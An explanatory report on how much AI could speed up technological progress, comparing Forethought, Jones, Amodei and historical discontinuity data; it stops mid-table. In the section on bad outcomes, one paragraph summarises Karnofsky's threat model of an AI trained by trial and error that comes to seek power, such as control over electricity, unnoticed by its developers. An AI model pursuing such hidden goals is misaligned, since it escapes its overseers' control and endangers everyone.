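# AI-accelerated technology development: how large the speed-up could be, and how to tell a good outcome from a bad one

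## Research speed-ups and why a large one could end very well or very badly

A research speed-up is the factor by which the calendar time needed to reach a given result shrinks. If a medicine that would have taken ten years to develop takes two, the speed-up is fivefold. Since the 1960s, a number of researchers have argued that AI systems able to do research and engineering could fit decades of technological progress into a few years, a far larger speed-up than any so far. Many add that the result could be extremely good or extremely bad for humanity, and some think the pace itself would be part of the danger.

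The statistician I. J. Good gave an early version of the argument in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). He imagined people building a machine as intelligent as a human baby, educating it, and then asking it to design a larger and more economical successor. He expected "an explosive development in science" at that stage, by which he meant progress far faster than any science had ever seen. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) argued that a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The term now means an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. Good added a condition, quoted by Gizmodo but omitted from shorter versions of the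 passage, that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. His dates were wrong. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and he later called such a machine more probable than not within the twentieth century (quoted at organism.earth).

Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), set aside general intelligence and asked what would happen if AI could automate all of the human activities that advance science and technology. Innovation today is limited by the number of human minds, which grows slowly. AI systems could copy themselves and come up with ways to make more and better AI systems. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, guessed in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI would deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025),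 Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, two researchers who study the transition to advanced AI, make the broadest claim, that a century of progress in technology as a whole within a decade is more likely than not.

### Four things called a speed-up

These claims are hard to compare, because writers use "speed-up" for at least four different things.

One kind of speed-up applies to a single step, such as reading the literature or analysing a dataset. *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, by the biologist Ran Blekhman (2026), describes two systems that speed up such steps, Co-Scientist from Google DeepMind and Robin from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse. Each took hours to review the literature, refine hypotheses and interpret data, which would typically take a research team weeks or months.

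A project speed-up covers the whole time from the first idea to the finished result, including waits for money, permits, materials and experiments, so it can be tiny even when one step becomes a hundred times faster.

A field speed-up is how much faster a whole discipline reaches some state of knowledge than it otherwise would have. Amodei's tenfold estimate for biology is of this kind. Running many more projects side by side can speed up a field even if no single project becomes shorter. Shorter projects may not speed up the field if the extra results are trivial or nobody has time to absorb them.

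The last kind of speed-up is that of technology as a whole, which is an average over fields and may hide large differences between them. Forethought expects the fastest progress in fields that can advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and much slower progress where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development and high-energy physics.

Some of the most striking numbers measure none of these. Blekhman cites a claim, based on early users' estimates, that one day's work by Kosmos, FutureHouse's more recent system, equals six months of research. The figure describes how much human work a run of the system replaces. It doesn't mean that a project finishes about 180 times faster, because the project may still have to wait for a laboratory. He also quotes Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, who called AlphaFold's protein-structure predictions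 the equivalent of "a billion years of PhD time done in one year". This figure also describes an amount of human work, rather than how much sooner the structures became available.

Both figures measure research effort, which is the total research work done by people and AI in a period, counted in human-researcher equivalents. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) gives another measure of effort, based on OpenAI's internal data. By mid-August 2026, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of AI agents for every human workday. Estimating a speed-up from such figures requires knowing what else the results depend on.

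### The bottleneck rule

A bottleneck is a step that cannot speed up as much as the rest and so limits the speed-up of the whole. For a project whose steps follow one another, the limit is easy to calculate. Let s be the share of the project's original time that goes to steps AI can accelerate, and let k be the factor by which it accelerates them. The remaining share, 1 − s, keeps its old length, while the accelerated share shrinks to s/k. The speed-up of the project is therefore

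speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era* (Hill and Marty, 2008) opens with a remark by Thomas Puzak of IBM: "Everyone knows Amdahl's Law, but quickly forgets it." People usually forget that k hardly matters once it is large. Even if the accelerated steps took no time, the speed-up could not exceed 1/(1 − s).

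Blekhman supposes that literature review and hypothesis generation take 5% of a project's time and that AI does them 100 times faster. In a 100-week project, those five weeks would shrink to about eight hours and the other 95 weeks would remain, for an overall speed-up of about 1.05. If AI instead accelerated work that takes 90% of the time by the same factor, 90 weeks would shrink to 0.9 and ten would remain. The project would then take 10.9 weeks, a speed-up of about 9.2.

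The ten slow weeks now make up more than nine-tenths of the shortened project. Making the AI ten times faster again would raise the speed-up only from 9.2 to 9.9, while cutting the slow part from ten weeks to five would raise it to about 17. Blekhman gives the example of a start-up, Capable, that has drawn this conclusion. It announced a laboratory that goes from AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the laboratory's six modules, drug design, is AI in the sense used here. The company also built its own animal facility, obtained approval for its protocols in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. The announcement covers one cycle of design and testing, which is far short of an approved drug, but it shows that the firm chose to spend money on the slow steps as well as on AI.

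The size of the speed-up then depends on s, and estimates of s differ widely. The slow steps Blekhman identifies in biomedicine are physical, institutional and human: 12 to 18 months from a grant application to an award, years to recruit patients, many months to breed mice of the right genotype, and further months for ethics and biosafety approvals. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same rule and gets a speed-up of nearly tenfold by assuming that about 90% of scientific labour is routine execution and about 10% is insight that has to come in sequence. It counts running assays and screening compounds as work that AI can accelerate, and treats insight as the bottleneck. Blekhman argues nearly the reverse, that AI makes ideas easy to produce and assays hold everything up. The 5% figure illustrates a principle and the 90% figure is the share that would produce Amodei's estimate; neither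 is a measurement.

One way to measure the share is to ask the people who did the work. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) used a questionnaire that asked researchers to take one biomedical project they had led or substantially contributed to, divide its months among the main research tasks, and then reconsider the project with the most capable AI imaginable. The questionnaire suggested a maximum acceleration of roughly 100-fold for cognitive tasks such as forming hypotheses. These answers depend on memory and on a hypothetical, but they at least tie s to real projects.

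The rule also assumes that the project stays the same, but AI might change the project. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) calculates that in computer chip design, a 20-fold acceleration of a step that takes 20% of the time yields an overall speed-up of only 1.235, but it warns against reading too much into this result. If AI also helps with specification, debugging and verification, the accelerated share grows. Teams can also run steps in parallel that they used to run in sequence. Amodei makes a similar point about biology, where a new experimental method might let researchers learn from cells in a dish what once required live animals. But if ideas become easier to produce, the queue for a laboratory can lengthen. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* warns that designs for experiments could multiply far faster than researchers can run them and interpret the results.

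In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), Karnofsky grants that AI able to do 99% of what research requires might have far less effect than AI able to do all of it. The remaining 1% could be running the experiments or getting regulatory clearance, and it may take much more than 1% of the time. If it takes a fifth of the time, automating the rest can speed up research at most fivefold. He replies that fully automating a few activities might be enough, such as making computers, solar panels and robots, because these feed one another's growth. He admits that he has not shown in detail how AI would avoid the bottlenecks.

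### What "very good" and "very bad" mean

In this report, a very good outcome is one that brings large and lasting improvements in health, wealth and collective decision-making. A very bad outcome is one that brings mass death, extinction, permanent loss of human control or entrenched tyranny. Many outcomes fall between these, including one in which the world becomes enormously richer but a few people hold most of the new wealth.

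If a speed-up goes well, Amodei expects reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, reductions of 95% or more in both cancer deaths and new cases, cures for most mental illness, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. He says he has no rigorous method for these predictions. Forethought suggests that a century's worth of technological progress might more than double average incomes, and that AI and robot labour could raise them much further. Better collective decisions are harder to picture, but Forethought's examples include AI systems with a public record of accurate forecasts, and AI negotiators that see a rival's secrets, settle a deal and then forget what they saw. Treaties could also become easier to verify. Most major countries would probably prefer that nobody develops biological weapons, but they cannot currently check easily that others comply.

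A large speed-up could end badly in several ways. It could produce a new weapon, such as an engineered pathogen. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of the people of Europe, and Forethought argues that an engineered pathogen could spread faster, resist treatment and kill most people on Earth unless countries had prepared substantial defences. People could also lose control to AI itself. Karnofsky points out that developers train modern AI systems by trial and error and cannot tell from the result what objectives the systems have. A system rewarded for advancing technology might come to seek something that was only associated with the reward, such as control over electric power, and its developers might not notice until it was powerful.

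AI could also entrench a tyranny without any accident. A dictator today depends on soldiers, police and officials who can refuse orders. If machines that always obeyed did those jobs, that check would disappear. Developers can also copy an AI system unchanged, so a regime could preserve its values for as long as it kept the copies running.

The same invention can contribute to a good outcome or a bad one. Surveillance that catches a bioterrorist can also find dissidents. A technology that lets two states bind their armies to a treaty could also let them make commitments that nobody can undo, even if both states come to regret them. We can therefore infer little about which outcome to expect just from knowing that research will speed up a great deal.

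### A century in ten years

To show why pace might matter in itself, Forethought imagines the discoveries and events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the ten years after 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925 and the first moon landing in mid-1929. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis, the 1962 confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union over nuclear missiles, lasts 31 hours instead of thirteen days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

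Robert F. Kennedy, the president's brother, took part in those deliberations. He later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within twenty-four hours, their decision would probably have been quite different and "filled with far more risks". This is one participant's recollection of one crisis, though he was well placed to judge it.

The danger in faster technological change comes from other processes, such as human decisions and institutions, keeping their old pace. Forethought calls this asymmetric acceleration. If every process in history had run ten times faster, including thought and conversation, only the dates would be different. But if technology had changed as much as it did between 1925 and 2025, over the same hundred years, while everyone was awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, people would have had a tenth of the usual time to understand each invention, argue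 about it and pass laws. This second case is more realistic. With faster research alone, diplomats would still talk at their usual speed, so a crisis would not get shorter, but new weapons and new disputes would probably arrive before governments had settled the previous ones.

Forethought accepts that AI advisers might also improve high-stakes decisions significantly, but expects human brains and institutional timetables to keep limiting decision-making. It does not claim that fast progress would be worse overall than slow progress. Fast progress would also bring protective technologies sooner, and richer societies tend to spend more on safety.

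Asymmetric acceleration is linked to the bottleneck rule because several of the delays on Blekhman's list, including ethics and biosafety approvals, exist so that a person stops and checks. These checks limit the speed-up as long as they keep their old pace. An institution that wants a larger speed-up has to make them faster or drop them, and faster checks may not be as good.

Four questions are therefore worth asking of any case of accelerated research, whether it produced a bomb or a vaccine:

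- How large was the speed-up, and was it of a step, a project, a field or technology as a whole?
- What limited it?
- Whom did it help, and whom did it harm?
- What could people have known beforehand?

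## The argument for a century of technology in a decade

Forethought's claim concerns the speed-up of technology as a whole, and its decade has no fixed dates. The ten years begin soon after AI systems contribute as much to research as all human researchers do, a point that the paper's authors, MacAskill and Moorhouse, call parity. They argue in six steps:

1. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year.
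2. AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year.
3. AI will probably reach parity within two decades.
4. After parity, AI research effort will keep growing at least fivefold a year for a decade.
5. A century of progress in a decade requires total research effort to grow about 600-fold or somewhat more.
6. Slow experiments and scarce equipment will not cancel the gain.

The last step is the most doubtful, because it depends on how far thinking can replace experiments, equipment and waiting. Some numbers in the earlier steps are poorly supported, but those steps leave a wide margin for error.

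### How fast research effort grows

The world has roughly ten million researchers. Forethought starts from an estimate that research effort grew by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2015, and rounds this to 4%. This growth may well slow, since the world's population now grows by only about 1% a year.

For AI, the paper multiplies two trends. The computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, an estimate based mainly on the stock of Nvidia chips and the revenue of AI companies. Running a model of a given ability also takes about a tenth of the computing power it took a year earlier. For example, in late 2022 OpenAI charged $20 for a million tokens (words or pieces of words) from its GPT-3.5 model. By early 2025, a model with a better score on a test of general knowledge cost about $0.04 for the same number of tokens, a 500-fold drop. Together, the two trends would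 let developers run 25 times as many copies of an equally able model each year. That is growth of 2,400% a year, or 600 times the human rate.

The tenfold figure is the less certain of the two. Prices also fall when chips get cheaper or sellers accept smaller margins, and neither change reduces the computing a model needs. Forethought also supports the figure with a theoretical argument. Larger training runs and better training methods are together equivalent to a tenfold increase in training computation each year, and the main text assumes that each doubling halves the cost of running a model. According to a footnote, however, halving that cost takes a fourfold increase. Efficiency would then grow only a little over threefold a year and AI research effort about eightfold, which is still far more than 4%.

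The 25-fold figure could also be too low. It counts every gain as more copies of the same researcher. Developers could instead run fewer but more capable researchers, which could matter more since the best human researchers in some fields are hundreds of times more productive than their peers. The figure also leaves out improvements made after the main training run, such as teaching models to use tools. Anthropic informally estimated that these improvements add another threefold gain each year, which would raise the total to 75-fold.

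### Parity, and what 2026 data add

Forethought describes parity in two ways. In a footnote, AI reaches parity when it contributes as much as doubling the number of human researchers would. In the main text, AI reaches parity when AI systems can together do almost all of the thinking that research requires. The argument depends on the second meaning, because AI could meet the first condition while doing half of the tasks superbly and the other half not at all, and adding more copies would then achieve little.

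The evidence for parity within two decades came from tests in early 2025. The best models outscored people with doctorates on difficult science questions and matched experts on machine-learning problems with time limits of up to about four hours. The length of tasks that leading models could complete was doubling about every seven months, and if that trend continued, they would be able to complete month-long tasks within three to six years. The paper acknowledged that such tests are tidier than real research, where people must choose a direction, coordinate with other teams and wait days for results.

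Newer data on task length point to faster progress. METR (2026), which measures the trend, reported in *Time Horizon 1.1* that the length of tasks AI can complete had doubled every 89 days since 2024. However, METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody has yet observed the trend for the month-long tasks that matter here. The paper's 2025 evidence also included scores above 70% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that Epoch AI (2026) now rates as a flawed benchmark. OpenAI's count of AI workdays is more recent, but it measures hours of work, not contributions to research.

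All this is relevant to when parity might come, but it does not show how fast AI research effort will grow afterwards, so the 25-fold rate remains an estimate from early 2025. Forethought acknowledges in its web version that larger training runs might bring smaller and smaller improvements. It adds that developers now get more of their gains from training models to reason, and that these gains must eventually slow to the growth rate of total computing power.

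The paper's argument therefore does not depend on 25-fold growth after parity. Its conservative case assumes that shortages of electric power have stopped training runs from growing and that AI does not accelerate its own improvement. Computing power for running models still doubles every year, a 1,000-fold rise over the decade, and efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, a 10,000-fold rise. Together, these increase AI research effort ten-million-fold, or about fivefold a year. (A later passage gives the lower estimate as ten billion, which does not match the paper's table.) If the footnote's less favourable ratio applied here, the 10,000-fold gain in training efficiency would make models run only 100 times more efficiently, and AI research effort would grow 100,000-fold.

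Total research effort would rise abruptly around the point where AI's contribution matches that of humans. If AI research effort grows 25-fold a year, it equals only 4% of human effort a year before parity and about 25 times human effort a year after. Someone tracking only the total would therefore see little change until shortly before parity.

### From research effort to technology

More effort does not bring proportionally more progress. Forethought uses an equation that economists call an idea production function:

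growth rate of A = c × A^(−b) × E^l

A is the level of technology, E is research effort and c is a constant. The exponents b and l describe two kinds of diminishing returns.

Economists call the first kind "fishing out". Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so each further advance takes more work. A larger b means ideas get harder to find more quickly. The argument uses b = 2.4, an estimate from the history of the American economy. With that value, doubling the level of technology cuts the growth from a given effort to about a fifth.

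The other kind, "stepping on toes", arises when people working at the same time duplicate each other's work. If l were 1, twice the effort would bring twice the progress. With the paper's value of l = 0.75, a hundred times the effort speeds up research only about thirtyfold. The right value for AI could be higher. The paper cites research attributing about half of the apparent duplication to a decline in researchers' average ability as the profession expands, and copies of an AI model do not become less able as their number grows. But copies of the same model may be unusually likely to have the same ideas.

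Under this equation, steady growth in effort eventually produces steady growth in technology, at l/b times the rate. With effort growing by 4% a year, technology grows by 0.75 × 4% / 2.4 = 1.25% a year. The measure of technology, A, is total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. A century of growth at 1.25% a year multiplies A by about 3.5, which is the "century of progress" that would have to fit into ten years.

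### How much effort a century would take

Forethought calculates its 600-fold figure in two steps. For technology to grow ten times faster immediately, research effort has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. To maintain that pace while ideas get harder to find, effort must then grow ten times faster than usual, at 40% a year, which multiplies it by about 29 over the decade, for a total increase of about 620-fold. In practice effort would rise gradually, and Forethought estimates that it would then have to grow by about 100% a year, or roughly 1,000-fold over the decade.

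A separate calculation, which is not in the paper, gives somewhat higher figures. Suppose that effort grows by the same percentage every year and ends the decade F times as large. The equation implies that A^b accumulates at a rate proportional to E^l. In an ordinary century, with effort growing at 4% a year, A^b rises by a factor of e^(4l). For the accelerated decade to match this,

0.4 × (F^l − 1) / ln F = e^(4l) − 1

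Solving for F gives about 900-fold growth if l = 1, about 2,700-fold if l = 0.75 and about 27,000-fold if l = 0.5. This means multiplying by between two and 2.8 each year. The figures exceed 620 because a steady rise delivers most of its effort near the end of the decade, while the paper's simplified path starts with a jump. By the same calculation, 1,000-fold growth with l = 0.75 would bring about 80 years of progress.

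The exponent b cancels out. If ideas get harder to find more quickly, there is less progress in the accelerated decade, but also in the ordinary century it is compared with. Uncertainty about that rate therefore matters less here than it first appears, if the past century is a fair baseline.

All three requirements are below 100,000, and therefore far below ten million. With l = 0.75, the conservative case gives about 280 years of progress by this method and more than 300 by the paper's own. If research needed only thinking, the paper's conclusion would hold despite large errors in almost every input.

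### When thinking is not enough

Research also needs people who handle equipment, pilot plants, and experiments that cannot start until earlier ones finish. Forethought accepts that piling up AI thinking becomes less useful if these do not grow with it. To allow for this, a footnote splits research effort into cognitive work C and physical inputs P:

E = C^0.7 × P^0.3

The 0.7 comes from the share of American research spending that pays for labour. The main text makes a round allowance of another tenfold increase in thinking, which raises its requirement from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. Applying the footnote's formula to the steady-growth calculation, with physical inputs held at their starting level, gives larger numbers:

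| Value of l | Growth in thinking required, if thinking is enough | Growth in thinking required, if physical inputs stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 900-fold | about 17,000-fold |
| 0.75 | about 2,700-fold | about 80,000-fold |
| 0.5 | about 27,000-fold | about 2 million-fold |

The ten-million-fold case still clears every row. The 100,000-fold case clears the middle row only narrowly and fails the last one.

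A bigger difficulty is that, in the equation, enough thinking can make up for any shortage of laboratories. If thinking grew ten-million-fold while laboratories stayed the same, E would still rise about 80,000-fold, meaning the world would make as much progress as if it had 80,000 times as many researchers and laboratories. That may be roughly true of pure mathematics, but it is hard to believe of cancer research.

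Another model, which appears only in a footnote of the paper, is much less favourable to its thesis. In this model, AI researchers start with the tasks they can do in parallel, so each further increase in their number leaves less useful work and more waiting. If progress then rises with the logarithm of research effort, a ten-million-fold increase in effort speeds it up only about thirteenfold, even if new ideas do not become harder to find. The authors say that the case then "no longer seems clear", and credit the economist Phil Trammell with the point.

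### Research as a bundle of tasks

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a set of tasks, from choosing a question to running a trial. People can do all of these tasks, and machines, which include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI, can do some of them. A laboratory divides a fixed budget among the tasks to progress as fast as possible.

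The result depends heavily on a number, θ, that describes how the tasks combine. At θ = 1, a gain in any task adds to the total and there are no bottlenecks. At θ = −1 the tasks combine as a harmonic mean, in which the weakest ones dominate. This is also how the bottleneck rule combines the parts of a computer program. If AI improves, the rate of progress initially rises by a factor of

[ m^(−q) × x × (1 − h(1 − g)) / g + h(1 − x) ]^(−1/q)

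The symbols have these meanings:

- m is the factor by which machines become more productive at their tasks.
- x is the share of research spending that goes to machines at the start.
- g is the share of tasks that machines do at the start.
- h is the share of today's human tasks that people still do afterwards.
- q is θ/(θ − 1), which equals one half when θ = −1.

In the United States and other rich countries, labour accounts for about two-thirds of research spending, so Jones sets x at one-third. Suppose that θ = −1 and that machines become infinitely good at everything they already do, but take over nothing new. The formula then gives a speed-up of (2/3)^(−2), or 2.25. By the ordinary bottleneck rule, removing the third of the work that machines do makes research 1.5 times faster. The laboratory can also spend the money it saves on the remaining human tasks, which speeds up research by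 another factor of 1.5. If AI improves only half of the machine tasks, because better software does not improve equipment such as telescopes, the speed-up falls to 1.44.

Taking over new tasks matters much more. If infinitely capable AI took over a quarter of the human tasks, progress would be four times faster, and if it took over 90% of them, up to 225 times faster. However capable AI is, it can't make progress ten times faster until it does about half of what human researchers do now. Past that point, more capable AI can make up for fewer automated tasks, and vice versa. With 80% of human tasks automated, machines about ten times more productive than today's would be enough.

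Jones uses the replication of machine-learning papers to show how one could predict a field's speed-up from data, though he does not do this for a whole field. A benchmark called PaperBench divides the replication of 20 papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks. In 2025 the best AI system managed 21% of the work. If people had previously done all of it, and AI now did that 21% instantly and at no cost, his formula with θ = −1 implies that replication could become at most 1/0.79², or 1.6, times faster. At 50% the limit would be four times, and at 90% it would be 100 times. Newer models would very likely score higher than 21%, and automating the last tasks would increase the speed-up more than automating the first. Replication also does not include choosing what to study, so the example covers only part of the field.

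The value of θ is therefore crucial, but the evidence for it is indirect. Jones cites his earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which found negative values in all of the hundreds of scientific and technical fields it covered, with a median near −1. That study compared teams of different people rather than the effects of better machines, so the same number may not apply. He also suggests an informal test of whether a field's progress sped up enormously when one of its important tasks became vastly easier. A computer can do in a minute a calculation for a large regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet progress in economics has not sped up nearly as much.

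The disagreement with Forethought is now about the value of θ. Forethought's formula for combining thinking with physical inputs corresponds to θ = 0, the point at which thinking can still make up for everything else. If instead θ = −1, AI makes all the thinking in research free from the first day, and the other 30% of research spending goes on things AI cannot improve, Jones's formula caps the initial speed-up at 1/0.3², or about elevenfold.

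The elevenfold speed-up does not account for fishing out. Combining it with the idea production function, and ignoring duplicated work, gives about 40 years of ordinary progress in a decade, well short of a century. With weaker bottlenecks (θ = −1/2), the figure is about 70 years. Neither paper contains these calculations, which combine two models built for different purposes. The result depends heavily on θ, and strong bottlenecks can keep the decade's progress well below a century's worth while still leaving it much faster than usual.

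### Amodei's tenfold estimate for biology

Amodei approaches the same problem without equations. He proposes asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much one more unit of intelligence adds when everything else stays the same, as economists do for labour or land. More intelligence may not help a laboratory that is waiting for its cells to grow, just as more pilots don't help an air force that has run out of planes.

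He lists five things that could hold progress back even when intelligence is plentiful. Cells, animals and hardware take a certain time to respond. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where there are many theories and too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic, and even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can. Laws, habits and the duty not to harm anyone also limit what can be done. Finally, nobody can break the laws of physics. He expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, for example by helping to build a bigger accelerator or reform clinical trials.

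His case for a tenfold speed-up in biology depends on a small class of discoveries. He thinks that about one discovery a year gives biologists a powerful new way to measure or intervene in living things, as CRISPR gene editing did, and that together these arguably drive more than half of the field's progress. A small number of people make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many could have been made earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but nobody turned it into a general tool for editing genes for another 25 years. Since most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, many teams of AI researchers could pursue them at once.

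This is a good reason to think that a lack of ideas sometimes slows biology, but it is weaker support for a tenfold speed-up. Looking back at successes makes the missing idea seem obvious and leaves out the clever ideas that failed when tested. People who succeed repeatedly may also have better laboratories and more money. Amodei also has a commercial interest in optimism about AI.

Amodei is more cautious about a hundredfold speed-up, because experiments and new instruments involve delays that no amount of intelligence can remove, and researchers must repeat some of them to learn. Suppose a treatment depends on five year-long experiments, each using the result of the one before. A million AI researchers could pursue a million such treatments side by side, but none would be ready in under five years. He is open to 1,000 years of biological progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical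 of 100 years in one. He is describing a minimum length for each project, which a fixed ratio like the one in the bottleneck rule describes badly.

His AI would perform, direct and improve nearly everything that biologists do, by controlling laboratory robots or by telling people which experiments to run. A robot can take over a human task such as running an assay, but a technician who follows an AI's instructions still works at human speed. By Jones's estimate, a tenfold speed-up in biology with θ = −1 would require AI to take over at least half of what human biologists do, and much of that work happens at a laboratory bench.

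### The replies about experiments and equipment

Forethought gives three reasons for thinking that physical limits will not prevent a century of progress in a decade.

The paper argues that overall progress depends on the average field, not the slowest, so rapid advances in mathematics and computing could make up for a standstill in medicine. Even experimental fields could advance through theory, reanalysis of old data, and simulations that replace some experiments. This argument works well for knowledge and invention, the broad sense of "progress" the paper adopts at the start, but less well for total factor productivity, the measure in its equation. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that average progress across fields does not translate directly into productivity, because a sector can shrink as it improves. When American farming became much more productive, people did not eat proportionally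 more, and farming fell to less than 1% of the economy. Jones calls this a "double bottleneck" because slow tasks hold back each field, and the slow fields then hold back the economy.

Another reply is that abundant thinking would make much better use of each experiment. If laboratory time were the scarce resource, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to designing the best possible experiments and analysing every result. Researchers who no longer had to do the thinking could run experiments, and investors would have strong reasons to build laboratories and, later, robots to staff them. This is the most persuasive of the three replies because it deals with the bottleneck directly. Jones's figures already account for part of it, since they assume that a laboratory moves its savings to the slow tasks. They don't account for better experiments, and no one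 has measured how much more an ideal experimenter could learn from the same equipment.

Building more equipment could make up much of the difference. Under the pessimistic assumption that θ = −1, achieving a full century of progress would require research budgets to average about twelve times their present level over the decade. Forethought gives a toy example in which automated factories double in number about every two and a half years. If budgets for research equipment grew at that pace from the start of the decade, and the supply of thinking were unlimited, the combined model would give about 80 years of progress. But the example assumes that factories can already build more factories without human labour, and Forethought describes the general-purpose robots of early 2025 as about as dexterous as an extremely drunk person.

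The remaining reply is that AI researchers could be better than human ones. They could train for the equivalent of a million years in an area of mathematics that is only five years old, master many fields at once and work on a problem for thousands of human lifetimes. These advantages would help most in fields where thinking is the scarce input. Where experiments are scarce, Jones's formula implies that more intelligence in the tasks AI already does would add little. Greater intelligence would help there mainly if it revealed a way to avoid the experiment.

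### Diffusion and the value of other work

Two further objections concern what faster research would accomplish, even though AI may become very capable. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish inventing a technology from putting it to use. Organisations must redesign their work, learn what the technology can safely do and satisfy regulators, and they can do this only as fast as people and institutions can change. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they first had to change their layout and how they organised production.

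Forethought allows for adoption lags of a few years, and argues that they would delay a century of progress in a decade but not prevent it. That is reasonable if each lag is short and fixed, but less convincing if many inventions compete for the attention of the same managers, engineers and regulators. Productivity statistics count a technology only once people use it, so a decade could produce a century's worth of designs but a much smaller rise in measured productivity. Slow adoption can also hold back research, because much of what laboratories use was invented by other people.

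Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett (2025) object to the emphasis on research in *Most AI Value Will Come from Broad Automation, Not from R&D*. They argue that formal research accounts for only a modest part of economic growth, and that accumulating equipment and automating ordinary work across the economy would be worth more than automating research. They also argue that AI that could do everything researchers do could also do many other jobs, so its effects would be visible throughout the economy before research was fully automated.

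If Erdil and Barnett are right, the jump at parity would be less sudden than the simple arithmetic implies, and governments would have more warning. A very fast decade could still come later, because an economy that had already automated much of its physical work could build laboratories and run experiments far more cheaply, as a large speed-up of research requires. Their order of events would therefore weaken one part of Forethought's argument, that thinking speeds up well before physical work does, but would make the physical bottleneck easier to overcome.

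The argument is strongest for fields where nearly all of the work is thinking. In those fields, a century of progress in ten years is plausible if AI takes over almost all of the thinking and its research effort then grows even a hundredth as much as the conservative case assumes. For technology as a whole, the evidence does not support calling such a speed-up "more likely than not". It would require either that thinking can replace experiments more easily than Jones's evidence suggests, or that the stock of laboratories and robots grows many times over within the decade. Several decades of progress in one is easier to defend, provided AI first reaches parity in the demanding sense of doing almost all the thinking.

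Much smaller speed-ups would also matter. Jones calculates that raising productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, an increase of less than half, would make living standards about 50 times higher after 150 years. Institutions would have generations to adapt to that acceleration, but only a few years to adapt to even half of what Forethought expects.

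## What past technology shows: sudden jumps and rising research effort

Forethought and Jones derive their estimates from equations. These estimates can be checked against history in two ways, and the results seem to conflict. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, searched the records of ships, bridges, explosives and other technologies for sudden jumps. It found ten that each advanced some measure by more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. A team of economists counted researchers and found that chips, crops and medicines improve little or no faster than they did decades ago, although far more research goes into them.

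### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts calls a sudden jump in a measure of technology a discontinuity and gives its size in years. To calculate the size, its researchers estimate how fast the measure was improving beforehand, work out how long that trend would have taken to reach the new value, and subtract the time that actually passed. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) counts every discontinuity of at least ten years and calls those of at least 100 years large.

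AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compares explosives by their relative effectiveness factor, the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match one kilogram of the explosive.

1. Gunpowder, which AI Impacts dates to about the year 800, had a factor of about 0.5. By 1942 the best explosive, hexanitrobenzene, had a factor of 1.85.
2. That is 1.89 doublings in 1,142 years, or one doubling every 605 years.
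3. In 1945 the first nuclear weapons reached a factor of about 4,500, roughly 2,430 times the previous record. That is 11.25 further doublings.
4. At 605 years each, those doublings would have taken about 6,800 years. Only three years had passed, so the discontinuity is still about 6,800 years, which AI Impacts rounds to 7,000.

The number of years depends as much on how slow the earlier trend was as on the size of the step. If explosives had been improving by a constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage, the same step would equal nearly four million years of progress. If the trend leaves out gunpowder, the figure is still more than 3,000 years. These figures don't measure how much research sped up. The people who built the bomb did not do 7,000 years of work in three. Nuclear reactions release far more energy per kilogram than chemical ones, so chemists might never have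 reached a factor of 4,500, however long they worked.

The first two transatlantic telegraph cables illustrate the same point. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* compares the fastest ways to send a 140-character message across the Atlantic. Before 1858, the message went by ship at about 14 knots. The first cable raised the effective speed to about 455 knots, a discontinuity of 2,085 years. The second cable, in 1866, raised it to more than 35,000 knots. The second gain was much larger, even as a multiple of the previous speed, but it counts for only 1,335 years because the first cable had already made the trend steeper.

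### Ten large and clear cases

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. It calls a discontinuity robust if a researcher judged it a clear departure from an established trend, rather than a surprising value after a few scattered ones.

| | All of at least 10 years | At least 100 years | Robust | Robust and at least 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
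| Trends with at least one (of 38) | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

Ten events produced the 14 discontinuities in the last column, because one event can appear in several trends.

| Event | Measure | Size in years |
|---|---|---|
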